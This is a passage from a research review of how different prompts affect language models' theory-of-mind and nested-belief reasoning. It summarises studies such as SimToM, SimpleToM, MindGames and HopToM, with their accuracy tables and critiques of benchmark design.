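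Annese and colleagues think the examples failed partly because they listed actions without representing what each participant knew or the downside of asking a question. They also suspect the prompt did too little to make the matcher consider objects it had not yet seen. In Distractor, the matcher had to realise that the director might be talking about something in a place only the director could see. This is harder than ignoring an object the director can't see, because the matcher has to consider a possibility that nothing in its own view suggests.

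### Following two people's knowledge through a conversation

In a real conversation, what each person knows changes with almost every remark. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025; presented at SIGDIAL 2026) used recordings of pairs of people searching a building. A searcher moved through the rooms while a director elsewhere gave audio instructions from an incomplete map. After each of 1,142 utterances in six dialogues, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma recorded both partners' beliefs, goals and commitments, and what each partner thought the other believed. Two people did the same from the transcripts, then produced a reference version using video of what the searcher saw.

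The clearest difference was in unsupported beliefs, plausible additions that the reference version neither confirmed nor contradicted. Claude's records contained about 1,500 of these, o3-mini's about 650 and Gemma's about 450, compared with about 230 in the records people made without the video. This resembles the over-reading that Arai and Ren found with single questions, but here a model has hundreds of opportunities to add something that nobody has said or shown.

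The total error counts are less reliable. Each model judged its own records, and Claude judged the people's. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judgements for one dialogue and found that 88% of the errors o3-mini reported in its own records were real, compared with 73% of those Claude reported in its own and only 52% of those Claude reported in the people's. People probably did better than their totals suggest, and a model could have had a low total because it missed its own mistakes.

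The study's error categories include the "belief contradiction", in which a record assigns the searcher and the director opposing beliefs about the same thing, such as which room a green box is in. But partners who see different things sometimes do hold opposing beliefs, and the definition doesn't clearly exclude such cases, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly noticing a misunderstanding.

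The transcripts also lacked some information because the searcher didn't mention everything they saw. People working without the video made many errors too. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tried other prompts early on, including chain-of-thought and prompts that gave the model a persona, and kept the plainer ones because they worked best. They give no scores for the alternatives, so the study doesn't show how much prompting could help.

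### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested the same prompt on both ordinary implicatures and matched items in which the speaker's knowledge changes the answer. The claim that prompting helps less when the speaker's knowledge matters therefore depends on comparing separate studies, which used different models, prompts, tasks and ways of scoring. For example, the summary of Grice's theory raised scores on PragMega, while worked examples did not help the agent in the Director Task.

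The polite deceits in PragMega come closest to a direct comparison, and Sato and colleagues found that the Gricean summary had no consistent effect on them. But in these items the *listener* lacks knowledge and the speaker is trying to mislead her, so a failure could result from the deception.

The Laura experiment would be easy to adapt to compare prompts. Researchers could give a model the same sentence about the letters with a direct prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt, or a summary of Grice's theory, and for each prompt vary only how many letters Laura has opened. A prompt that just makes the model look for hidden meanings should strengthen the "not all" reading however many letters she has opened, which would be a mistake when she has opened only one. If the prompt gets the model to reason about what Laura knows, it should strengthen that reading only when she has opened all three.

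## Prompts that ask the model to take another person's view

A perspective prompt has the model work out what a particular person has seen, knows or intends before it answers. This might help a model that overlooks what Laura has seen. The theory-of-mind prompt that Cao and colleagues used on implied meaning is a loose version, since it covers only what the speaker thinks or wants. Researchers have tested stricter versions mostly on false-belief stories like the one about Sally's marble, where the right answer is easier to establish.

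### Removing what a character doesn't know

In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a two-prompt method called SimToM. The first prompt gives the model a story and asks which events a named character knows about. The second gives it only those events, tells it that it is that character, and asks the question. The method follows simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position and reasoning as they would for themselves.

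In one story, a woman making a latte fills a cup with steamed whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man replaces it with oat milk. She then adds cinnamon while he isn't looking, and both of them watch the customer receive the drink. The question is which latte the woman believes the customer got. A model that reads the whole story often names the actual drink, oat milk with cinnamon.

In SimToM, the first prompt should remove the swap and keep the rest, leaving a story in which the woman steamed whole milk, added cinnamon and served the drink. The second prompt then has an easy answer, whole milk with cinnamon. For a question about the man, the first prompt should keep the swap and remove the cinnamon.

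All the reasoning about the woman's mind happens in the first step. In the second, the model only has to identify which drink the shortened story describes. The same filter can't determine what the man thinks the woman believes, because that also depends on which events he knows she saw.

Wilf and colleagues used two tests, ToMi and BigToM, with two answer options per question. A program filled in templates to produce ToMi's stories, which are like Sally's. GPT-4 wrote BigToM's stories, which are more natural. Both tests include true-belief questions, where the character knows about the change, so the right answer is the current situation.

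| Test and model | False belief, direct | Chain-of-thought | SimToM | True belief, direct | Chain-of-thought | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, GPT-3.5 | 67.3 | 34.0 | 81.0 | 54.3 | 77.5 | 51.0 |
| ToMi, GPT-4 | 25.5 | 74.3 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 61.8 | 81.8 |
| BigToM, GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 56.3 | 70.5 | 91.8 | 95.5 | 92.8 |
| BigToM, GPT-4 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 98.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Wilf and colleagues. The ToMi figures average first- and second-order questions.*

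GPT-4's improvement on ToMi is the most convincing. Its accuracy on first-order false-belief questions rose from 2% with a direct prompt to 95%, and it still answered most true-belief questions correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved on false-belief questions, but its accuracy on true-belief questions was no better than guessing. It may have removed events that the character had seen, which would produce the right answer to a false-belief question and the wrong answer to a true-belief one.

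The prompts also gave the model instructions beyond asking what a character knows. For ToMi, the first prompt included rules, such as that characters know about everything that happens in a room while they are in it and nothing that happens there after they leave. Giving the baselines the same rules barely changed GPT-3.5's overall accuracy, and Wilf and colleagues concluded that the rules made no difference. But with the rules, chain-of-thought's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 34.0% to 78.8%, almost matching SimToM, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell to 48.0%. SimToM still led by about six points overall, mostly because of questions about plain facts. For BigToM, the first prompt told the GPT models to check whether the last sentence says the character notices the change and, if not, to keep only what came before the change. Those instructions fit BigToM's template but few other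 stories.

Further tests with GPT-3.5 show that hiding events improves accuracy. When one prompt asked for both steps, so that the whole story stayed in view, accuracy on false beliefs fell from 81.0% to 58.8% on ToMi and from 70.5% to 50.8% on BigToM. Two prompts with ordinary step-by-step reasoning in place of the filter scored even lower, at 31.8% and 37.3%. When people did the filtering, the model scored 96% on both tests, so most of its remaining errors came from shortening the story badly. Three solved examples of filtering raised its scores to 85.5% and 90.5%.

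SimToM works by removing information, which suits stories whose narrator knows everything. Wilf and colleagues also tried it on 30 questions about real texts such as blog posts, where the model often had to add information. One question was why the writer's love interest had not replied to a message. The model correctly guessed that the person was busy with schoolwork, but in other cases it invented things. Omar's answer to Lena raises the same difficulty, because she has nothing to remove from it and needs to supply what he has in mind.

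### Solved examples of false-belief reasoning

An alternative to a separate filtering step is to show the model how someone else's ignorance affects an answer. Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, used 16 short stories. In one, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister borrows them and leaves them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes the shoes are under the dress. The prompt contained two solved examples, including one in which Ian eats the lasagna that Anne left in a blue dish and refills the dish with spaghetti. The solution includes the reasoning that Anne doesn't know this because she wasn't there.

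With both examples and an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's score rose from nearly 80% to 100%, text-davinci-003's rose 20 points to 83%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose 41 points to 91%. People averaged 87%, though they had only 18 seconds to read each story and could not look back at it when the question appeared.

These gains are weak evidence that the examples taught the models to take a perspective. GPT-3.5-Turbo had mostly failed by replying that the story didn't give enough information, so the examples may only have shown it that it should commit to an answer. Solved examples about photographs or physical events, which involved nobody's beliefs, also helped GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 with the questions they had got wrong. GPT-4 had only four such questions and text-davinci-003 had six, too few to show whether examples about beliefs work better. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation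 of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that solved examples generally help on theory-of-mind tests, but that asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples helps inconsistently.

### Starting the answer in someone else's shoes

Many questions about other minds, such as what a person wants or feels in a conversation, don't involve an event that somebody missed, so there is nothing to filter out. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, designed a method for such cases called Shoes-of-Others prefilling. It starts the model's reply with "Let's put ourselves in {name}'s shoes", using the name of the character in the question, and has the model continue from there.

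Shinoda and colleagues tested the prefilled sentence on ToMATO, which uses conversations, and the English part of ToMBench, which uses short narratives. The four-option questions cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. To separate the effect of the words from the effect of prefilling, they also put the sentence at the end of the prompt, and they tested "Let's think step-by-step" in both positions.

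| Test and model | Direct | Step-by-step in prompt | Shoes in prompt | Step-by-step prefilled | Shoes prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO, Mistral-7B | 65.5 | 67.2 | 67.1 | 65.1 | 67.6 |
| ToMATO, Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 25.6 | 51.6 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| ToMATO, Llama-3-70B | 81.4 | 81.6 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| ToMBench, Mistral-7B | 49.3 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 48.1 | 52.1 |
| ToMBench, Llama-3-8B | 49.2 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 54.6 | 59.2 |
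| ToMBench, Llama-3-70B | 66.0 | 64.2 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

*Average accuracy on first-order questions, in per cent, from Shinoda and colleagues.*

Shoes-of-Others prefilling had the highest average in every row. It beat a direct prompt by 10 points or more for Llama-3-8B but by less than three for the other two models, which did nearly as well when the same sentence was put in the prompt instead. Llama-3-8B's results may reflect the form of its answers more than perspective. With a step-by-step instruction it scored 25.6%, which is what guessing would produce, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Comparing the two kinds of prefilling avoids most of this problem, and Shoes-of-Others was ahead by 2.5 to 6.7 points in that comparison.

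On second-order false beliefs, that advantage almost disappeared. Shoes-of-Others prefilling raised Llama-3-8B's score from 32.8% to 50.6%, while step-by-step prefilling raised it to 51.2%. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, Shoes-of-Others was only about one point better than step-by-step prefilling. So starting the reply with some reasoning helped, but mentioning the character's position added very little.

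Shinoda and colleagues think the method works by making the model's reasoning more faithful, meaning that it accurately explains the answer. They had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of reasoning texts from Llama-3-8B that led to correct answers, with one text in each pair from each kind of prefilling. Accuracy tended to rise most on the kinds of mental state for which GPT-4o mini more often chose the Shoes-of-Others reasoning. Longer reasoning did not reliably go with higher accuracy. But because GPT-4o mini read only the text, it could assess whether the reasoning supported the answer but not whether it produced the answer. A correlation across a handful of categories is also weak evidence that more faithful reasoning caused the gains.

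Replacing the character's name in the prompt with "others'" also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy, from 62.8% to 29.4% on ToMATO and from 63.2% to 43.0% on ToMBench. This may show that the prompt needs to specify whose view to take. Another slight rewording, "in shoes of others", resulted in 16.2% accuracy on ToMATO, well below guessing, so the model may again have failed to produce usable answers.

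### Knowing what someone knows, and using it

Many of the questions in these tests are directly about a mental state, which signals to the model that the mental state matters. BigToM also includes questions about what a character will do, but its stories state whether the character noticed the change. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) includes questions that require the model to recognise without such a cue that someone's knowledge matters. In a typical two-sentence story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it from a supermarket shelf to the cashier. The awareness question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. The behaviour question is whether she will pay for the chips or report them. For the judgment question, the model is told that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. The stories leave out words like "see" and "notice", so the model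 has to infer from everyday knowledge that nobody can see into a closed can.

Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three annotators judged valid in every respect. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the awareness questions correctly, 49.5% of the behaviour questions and 15.3% of the judgment questions. Guessing would score 50% on each, so GPT-4o's judgments were systematically wrong, as if Mary had known what the reader knows. Newer reasoning models did better but still scored highest on awareness and lowest on judgment. GPT-5 scored 98.5%, 64.4% and 40.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3%, 73.8% and 65.8%.

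The gap is partly a product of the test's design. The main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no". A model that tends to give negative answers would do very well on that question without considering what Mary knows. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on awareness while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The same tendency would make a model do very badly on judgment, where the right answer is always "reasonable". Stories in which Mary knows about the mould would reveal this tendency.

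Gu and colleagues added a reminder to help models use what they had already inferred. The model first answers the awareness question, and the researchers then include that question and the model's answer in the prompt for the behaviour or judgment question. They compared this with an instruction to consider everyone's mental state and with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

| Question and model | Direct | Instruction | Chain-of-thought | Reminder |
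|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, GPT-4o | 49.5 | 47.3 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| Behaviour, Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 89.5 |
| Behaviour, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 96.9 |
| Judgment, GPT-4o | 15.3 | 14.9 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Judgment, Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 9.9 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Judgment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 84.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Gu and colleagues.*

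The general instruction had almost no effect, while the reminder raised every model's behaviour score by about 30 points. This seems to be because the reminder gives the model a specific conclusion about Mary, which it may not reach through step-by-step reasoning. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o's reasoning didn't address how the neighbour could know about the snake. It said that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, would put safety first and call animal control.

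In Wagner and colleagues' terms, the reminder removes the need to decide whether to model another mind, as does a direct question about awareness. The reminder helped GPT-4o and Llama much less with judgment. Those models may have judged Mary's action by its result, since buying mouldy chips is a bad outcome whether or not she knew about the mould.

### Missing capacity or unused competence

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, set out two hypotheses about such failures. Models may lack some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to a behaviour, and so need better abilities. Or they may have the relevant knowledge but apply it inconsistently, in which case the right help when they answer should recover much of the lost accuracy.

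The tests covered three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. With a direct prompt, Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states in SimpleToM 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%.

Saxena and colleagues compared prompts like this to giving the model solved examples and to briefly updating its weights. For each update, they added a small set of parameters to the model, trained these for three steps on the solved questions, had the model answer the new question, and then reset the parameters. The updates used the same solved questions as the examples, so the comparison shows whether a model gains more from reading them or from training on them.

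| Question and model | Direct | Reminder | Solved example | Weight update | Reminder and update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 55.0 | 66.4 |
| Behaviour, Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 37.1 | 69.7 |
| Behaviour, GPT-oss-20B | 69.6 | 74.8 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 77.3 |
| Judgment, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 | 85.4 | 45.4 | 74.5 | 86.4 |
| Judgment, Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2 | 34.0 | 14.0 | 26.4 | 33.7 |
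| Judgment, GPT-oss-20B | 3.1 | 17.6 | 26.8 | 5.3 | 18.7 |

*Accuracy on SimpleToM in per cent, from Saxena and colleagues.*

The reminder helped in every row and accounted for most of the gain when combined with an update. The solved example improved Llama's predictions of behaviour slightly more than the reminder did, but it worsened Llama's judgments and lowered Qwen's judgment score by almost 29 points. The example was always a behaviour question, so it may have taught these models how to answer behaviour questions but little about Mary's mind.

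Differences in scoring can be as large as some of these effects. Gu and colleagues had also tested Llama-3.1-8B, and got 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment with a direct prompt. Saxena and colleagues counted the option the model gave the highest total probability as its answer, instead of having it write one. The models therefore apparently wrote no reasoning even when the prompt asked them to think step by step, which especially handicaps GPT-oss-20B, a reasoning model.

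The other three benchmarks are harder. Hi-ToM tests nested beliefs. OpenToM has questions about characters' attitudes and about what follows from events they know of. One example is how a basket's fullness has changed, from Amir's perspective, after he sees Diego move a scarf out of it. DynToM's questions cover two characters' beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions across five scenes, including how these change.

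| Benchmark and model | Direct | Best prompt | Related examples | Unrelated examples | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4 | 77.0 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 70.8 |
| SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5 | 65.5 | 59.8 | 57.4 | 54.2 |
| SimpleToM, GPT-oss-20B | 57.6 | 64.1 | 66.7 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| Hi-ToM, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 | 43.8 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 40.7 |
| Hi-ToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4 | 47.5 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 54.4 |
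| Hi-ToM, GPT-oss-20B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 39.5 | 29.3 | 47.3 |
| OpenToM, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5 | 45.6 | 60.4 | 42.3 | 40.5 |
| OpenToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 48.5 | 43.1 |
| OpenToM, GPT-oss-20B | 35.6 | 35.8 | 28.9 | 27.8 | 36.0 |
| DynToM, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 38.4 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| DynToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 24.5 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 20.7 |
| DynToM, GPT-oss-20B | 13.0 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 13.2 |

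*Overall accuracy in per cent, from Saxena and colleagues. Related examples share the question's narrative or, in SimpleToM, its kind of situation. Weight updates used the related examples.*

Related examples, which are other questions about the same narrative with their correct answers, raised Qwen's and Llama's scores on Hi-ToM and OpenToM by 14 to 20 points and look like the most effective help on those benchmarks. But Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that these examples may reveal relevant facts. When the examples came from other narratives, Llama's gain on Hi-ToM fell from 18.9 points to 1.1, and Qwen's gain on OpenToM fell from 19.9 to 1.8, so most of the benefit in those cases probably came from information about the story. On DynToM, Llama kept 10.7 points of its 12.9-point gain, so there the examples taught it something more general.

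The weight updates raised Llama's and GPT-oss's scores on Hi-ToM by 13 points or more, but the gains disappeared when Saxena and colleagues trained the models on the narratives without any answers.

No prompt was best in every case. The reminder applies only to SimpleToM, and SimToM was best only for Qwen on OpenToM. This was a weak test of SimToM because the second prompt still contained the full story alongside the model's notes on each character's view. The single-prompt experiment by Wilf and colleagues suggests that leaving the full story in the prompt removes much of the benefit.

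As a control on DynToM, Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for each scene. With this table, answering a question about how someone's belief changed should only require reading down a column. Yet accuracy was 42.2% for Qwen, 22.0% for Llama and 14.5% for GPT-oss. These scores were 1.5 to 6.5 points higher than with a direct prompt, and GPT-oss was still around chance, since each question had seven or eight options. A model can therefore fail to use the relevant mental states even when they are all in its prompt.

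These results suggest that the models lack the capacity, but don't prove it. Llama scored higher with solved examples (32.6%) than with the correct table, so its score with the table understates what it can do. The scoring method may also have lowered the results, because summing the log-probabilities of an option's words favours short options, and because the models had to compare five scenes in one step without writing out their reasoning.

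The reminder is the best evidence that models have competence they don't use, since it contains only the model's own answer. This evidence is weaker if Llama's 99.4% on awareness partly reflects a habit of saying "no", because the reminder then gave it a correct fact that it had not really worked out. Saxena and colleagues conclude only that direct prompts understate what models can achieve, and they leave open whether models lack the capacity.

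The experiments also don't show whether larger models behave the same way on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, SimpleToM, the results for GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-405B show that the gap exists well above 20 billion parameters.

### Finding out what someone knows

Someone can remind the model of the fact that matters only after identifying it. In a conversation, the model may have to realise that it lacks that fact, ask for it and then act on the answer. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a persuasion game called MindGames.

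A persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A from three proposals, A, B and C. The target initially prefers C and lacks four facts about the proposals. Learning two particular facts would make it choose A, but learning all four would make it choose B. The persuader knows everything about the proposals and may withhold facts but not lie. In the revealed condition, the persuader also sees the target's information and preferences. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about them. The target is a program that always makes the best choice given its information. It answers questions about its information and preferences truthfully but never volunteers anything.

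OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games in the revealed condition, compared with 22% for people. In the hidden condition, people won 29% and o1-preview won 18%, which was not reliably better than chance. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of their games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview typically disclosed 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people.

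Moore and colleagues also tried different prompts in the hidden condition, with 20 games for each. A hint that the persuader might ask about the target's preferences did not improve o1-preview's results. Showing it an example of a successful game raised its success rate from 20% to 60%. Making it choose on every turn between asking and disclosing raised the rate to 80%, about as high as in the revealed condition. So o1-preview could use the answers it got, and its main difficulty was deciding to ask. Models without built-in reasoning also asked more under these prompts, in some cases every time, but won no more often. They may have had trouble using the answers as well.

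Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with the later model o3, then replaced the program with people. In one experiment these people played a role with preferences the researchers had set, and in another they followed their own views.

| Target | Revealed, o3 | Revealed, people | Hidden, o3 | Hidden, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
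| Program | 65 | 22 | 6 | 29 |
| People playing a role | 66 | 35 | 51 | 34 |
| People with their own views | 94 | 54 | 43 | 37 |

*Share of games the persuader won, in per cent, from Moore and colleagues.*

Against the program, o3 failed in the same way as o1-preview. In the hidden condition, it disclosed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while people disclosed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates cues with mental states but doesn't reason about those states as causes of behaviour. They acknowledge that weak planning over several steps, limited working memory or an unusually unhelpful partner could produce the same result. o1-preview improved when it had to choose between asking and disclosing, which fits a planning problem better than a general inability to use what someone knows, but 20 games with an older model aren't enough evidence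 to rule out either explanation.

Against people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders while asking very little, although its lead in the hidden condition could have been due to chance. With role-playing targets in the hidden condition, it asked about their knowledge or preferences only 0.4 times per game and won 51% of games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. People often volunteered what they knew or wanted, and some accepted the persuader's proposal when they lost nothing by doing so. The samples are small, with 18 to 62 games per condition, because the researchers excluded many games in which the target's initial choice didn't match their preferences. Even so, the difference between 51% and 2% is large enough to show that a model can persuade people without finding out what they know.

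## Why accuracy falls when beliefs are nested

A nested question depends on what each person saw and on who knows what the others saw, so reducing a story to what one person has seen isn't enough to answer it.

Suppose a cake is on a shelf while Amy, Ben and Carol are in the kitchen. Carol leaves, and Ben moves the cake to the fridge while Amy watches. Then Ben leaves too, and Amy moves the cake to a box. Carol sees this through the window, but Amy doesn't notice her. Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?

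The question is easier to answer by adding one person at a time. Amy put the cake in the box, so she thinks it is there. She knows Ben had already left, so she thinks he believes it is in the fridge. She also knows that Ben saw Carol leave before he moved the cake, so she thinks he believes Carol still thinks it is on the shelf. The answer is the shelf, even though Carol knows about the box, because neither Amy nor Ben knows that she does.

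| Question | Event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Amy think the cake is? | Amy moves it to the box | Box |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? | Ben moves it to the fridge | Fridge |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? | All three see it on the shelf | Shelf |

### Early failures and successes

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), now usually written Hi-ToM, introduced a test with questions like this up to fourth order. Five people enter a room and go out one by one, and each may move an object before leaving. In some stories they later make false claims, publicly or privately, about where it is. Each story has five multiple-choice questions, ranging from where the object really is to where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is.

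GPT-4 answered 58% of the questions correctly with a direct prompt and 60% with a chain-of-thought prompt. He et al. also used a stricter score, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also answered every lower-order question about the same story correctly. This score fell from nearly 100% for questions about reality to nearly zero for fourth-order questions. The stricter score cannot rise as the order increases, but ordinary accuracy also dropped sharply.

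These scores are out of date, but the errors are still informative. GPT-4's fourth-order answer matched its first-order answer for the same story 59.8% of the time, although the correct answers matched only 22.2% of the time. In Hi-ToM, the first-order question is about the person the fourth-order question names last. So GPT-4 was often giving that person's own belief, the equivalent of Carol's belief about the cake.

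Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, got a much better result from the same model. They wrote seven short stories about subjects such as rivalry at work and marital infidelity, with true-or-false statements about what the characters think and feel. GPT-4 judged 89% of the statements correctly and adults 90%. At sixth order, GPT-4 scored 93% and adults 82%. The paper counts the respondent's own mind as the first order, so its sixth order is the fifth by the count used for the cake.

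GPT-4 did this without solved examples or written reasoning, and it could not have memorised the stories, which were new. Each of 29,259 people judged one statement, and Street and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the majority's answer, a demanding benchmark because the majority is usually more accurate than a typical individual. GPT-4's lead at sixth order is less certain, because it rests on 14 statements and was not statistically significant. Adults did significantly better at fifth order, scoring 98% against GPT-4's 82%. GPT-4 still matched adults on the test as a whole, although it was already an old model when the study appeared in January 2026.

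### Counting events as well as minds

GPT-4 nearly always failed on four nested minds in one test but matched adults on more than four in another. The second test was easier because its stories were simpler and its true-or-false statements were easier to guess. But the number of minds in a question may also be a poor measure of how hard it is, as You, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Belief Nesting*.

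If Ben and Carol had stayed in the kitchen and watched together as Amy put the cake in the box, the question about what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks would have the same wording and involve the same three people. But the answer would be the box at every layer, so anyone who knew where the cake was could give it.

To capture this difference, You and colleagues define a question's effective order. Suppose the question names the people *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ, starting with the outermost. For each *j* from 1 to *k*, take the chain made up of the first *j* people and find the latest event that settles what this chain believes. Call that event *s*ⱼ. The effective order is the number of different events on the resulting list:

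*r* = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

A question has full effective order when *r* = *k*, so that every layer depends on a different event.

An event determines Amy's own belief if it changes what she believes. It determines a longer chain of beliefs only if Amy observed it and each person in the chain is aware that the next one knows about it. Carol saw Amy move the cake to the box, so this event determines what Carol thinks Amy thinks. Amy didn't know Carol was there, so it doesn't determine what Amy thinks Carol thinks. In the original story, the three chains depend on the third, second and first events, so *r* is 3. When everyone watches the last move together, all three depend on the third event, so *r* is 1.

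Effective order does not measure how much reasoning an answer takes, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who ignored Amy and worked out only what Ben thinks Carol thinks would also answer "the shelf". The definition builds its chains from the outermost person inwards, so it doesn't account for a shortcut that leaves that person out.

### How much nesting older tests required

You et al. calculated the effective order of questions in three earlier tests. The table gives the results for each test at the highest order that test covers.

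| Test | Order | Questions | Average effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

*Calculated by You and colleagues from the tests' own records of events.*

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four distinct events, and 89 need no more than two. This is most often because an added person shares an event with the people already in the chain, as Carol would if she and Ben had left the kitchen together. In other cases, people leave at different times, but nobody moves the object in between. Sometimes a single remark states several layers of belief, for example if Amy hears that Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is in the fridge.

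Hi-ToM's design makes full effective order rare in fourth-order questions. When people enter together and leave one by one, the answer to a nested question is wherever the object was when the first of the named people left. Adding another person to the question changes which departure matters only if that person left before everyone already named. So a fourth-order question can have full effective order only if the person it names last left first, the person it names third left second, and so on. If the four people are named in random order, the chance of this is 1 in 24, or about 4%, and it is even lower because people don't always move the object before they leave. All three questions with full effective order come from stories with false claims, which add further events.

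Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a related problem by asking a language model to look for simple rules that give the right answers. For Hi-ToM, one rule is to say where the object was when the outermost person left. They report that this rule answers 95% of all questions correctly, and 99% of those at third and fourth order. In the cake example, the rule gives the wrong answer, the box.

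The 99% is hard to reconcile with the audit by You and colleagues, in which only 85% of fourth-order answers matched the answer for any shorter chain or the object's real location. The rule normally returns the outermost person's own belief, which is the answer for a shorter chain. The two groups may have used different versions of the questions. Both results mean that a model can get most fourth-order questions right without keeping four perspectives apart. Zhong and colleagues first suspected a shortcut when a model they had trained scored higher on third- and fourth-order questions (over 95%) than on first- and second-order ones (89.5%).

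Hi-ToM's answer key is also unreliable. The published test contains two copies of each question, and for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions the copies have different official answers. At most one of the two can be right, so even a perfect model could score no more than 77% on the fourth-order questions across both copies.

Given the audit's findings, a model's score on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, whether high or low, is poor evidence of whether it can handle four nested perspectives. Most of the questions GPT-4 failed in 2023 needed only one or two events to answer. Long stories, false claims and errors in the answer key may explain more of those failures than the nesting does.

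The same criticism applies, with less certainty, to the test by Street and colleagues. The test has no record of events, so You and colleagues had a language model identify them, and many of the statements concern wishes and feelings, which a single event doesn't settle as clearly as it settles a belief about where a cake is. On this analysis, statements at the highest published level depend on two events on average, and none above the third level has full effective order. For 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three nested minds, the story states the nested thought outright, so a reader only has to find it.

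GPT-4's 93% is therefore weak evidence that it could reason at sixth order. But the adults judged the same statements and could use the same shortcuts, so the finding that GPT-4 matched them on this test still holds. Street and colleagues call for more varied tests before concluding that models have this ability in general.

### Questions that need every layer

You and colleagues decided who would see what in their own test, HopToM, before they wrote any stories. They designed ten patterns of events, made ten variants of each with different names and settings, and wrote every variant as both a narrative and a dialogue. Each of the 200 texts has five questions with full effective order, one at each order from first to fifth, and four control questions, which name just as many people but mostly depend on fewer events. Models must answer in their own words.

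| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

*Accuracy on questions with full effective order, in per cent, with a direct prompt, from You and colleagues.*

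Average accuracy fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth, and even GPT-6 Sol, the best of the four, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. Two of the models scored slightly higher at fifth order than at fourth, but this probably doesn't reflect better reasoning. In these questions, as with the cake, each added person points to an earlier event. The answer at fifth order therefore tends to be one of the first places in the story, and a model that just names an early location will sometimes be right.

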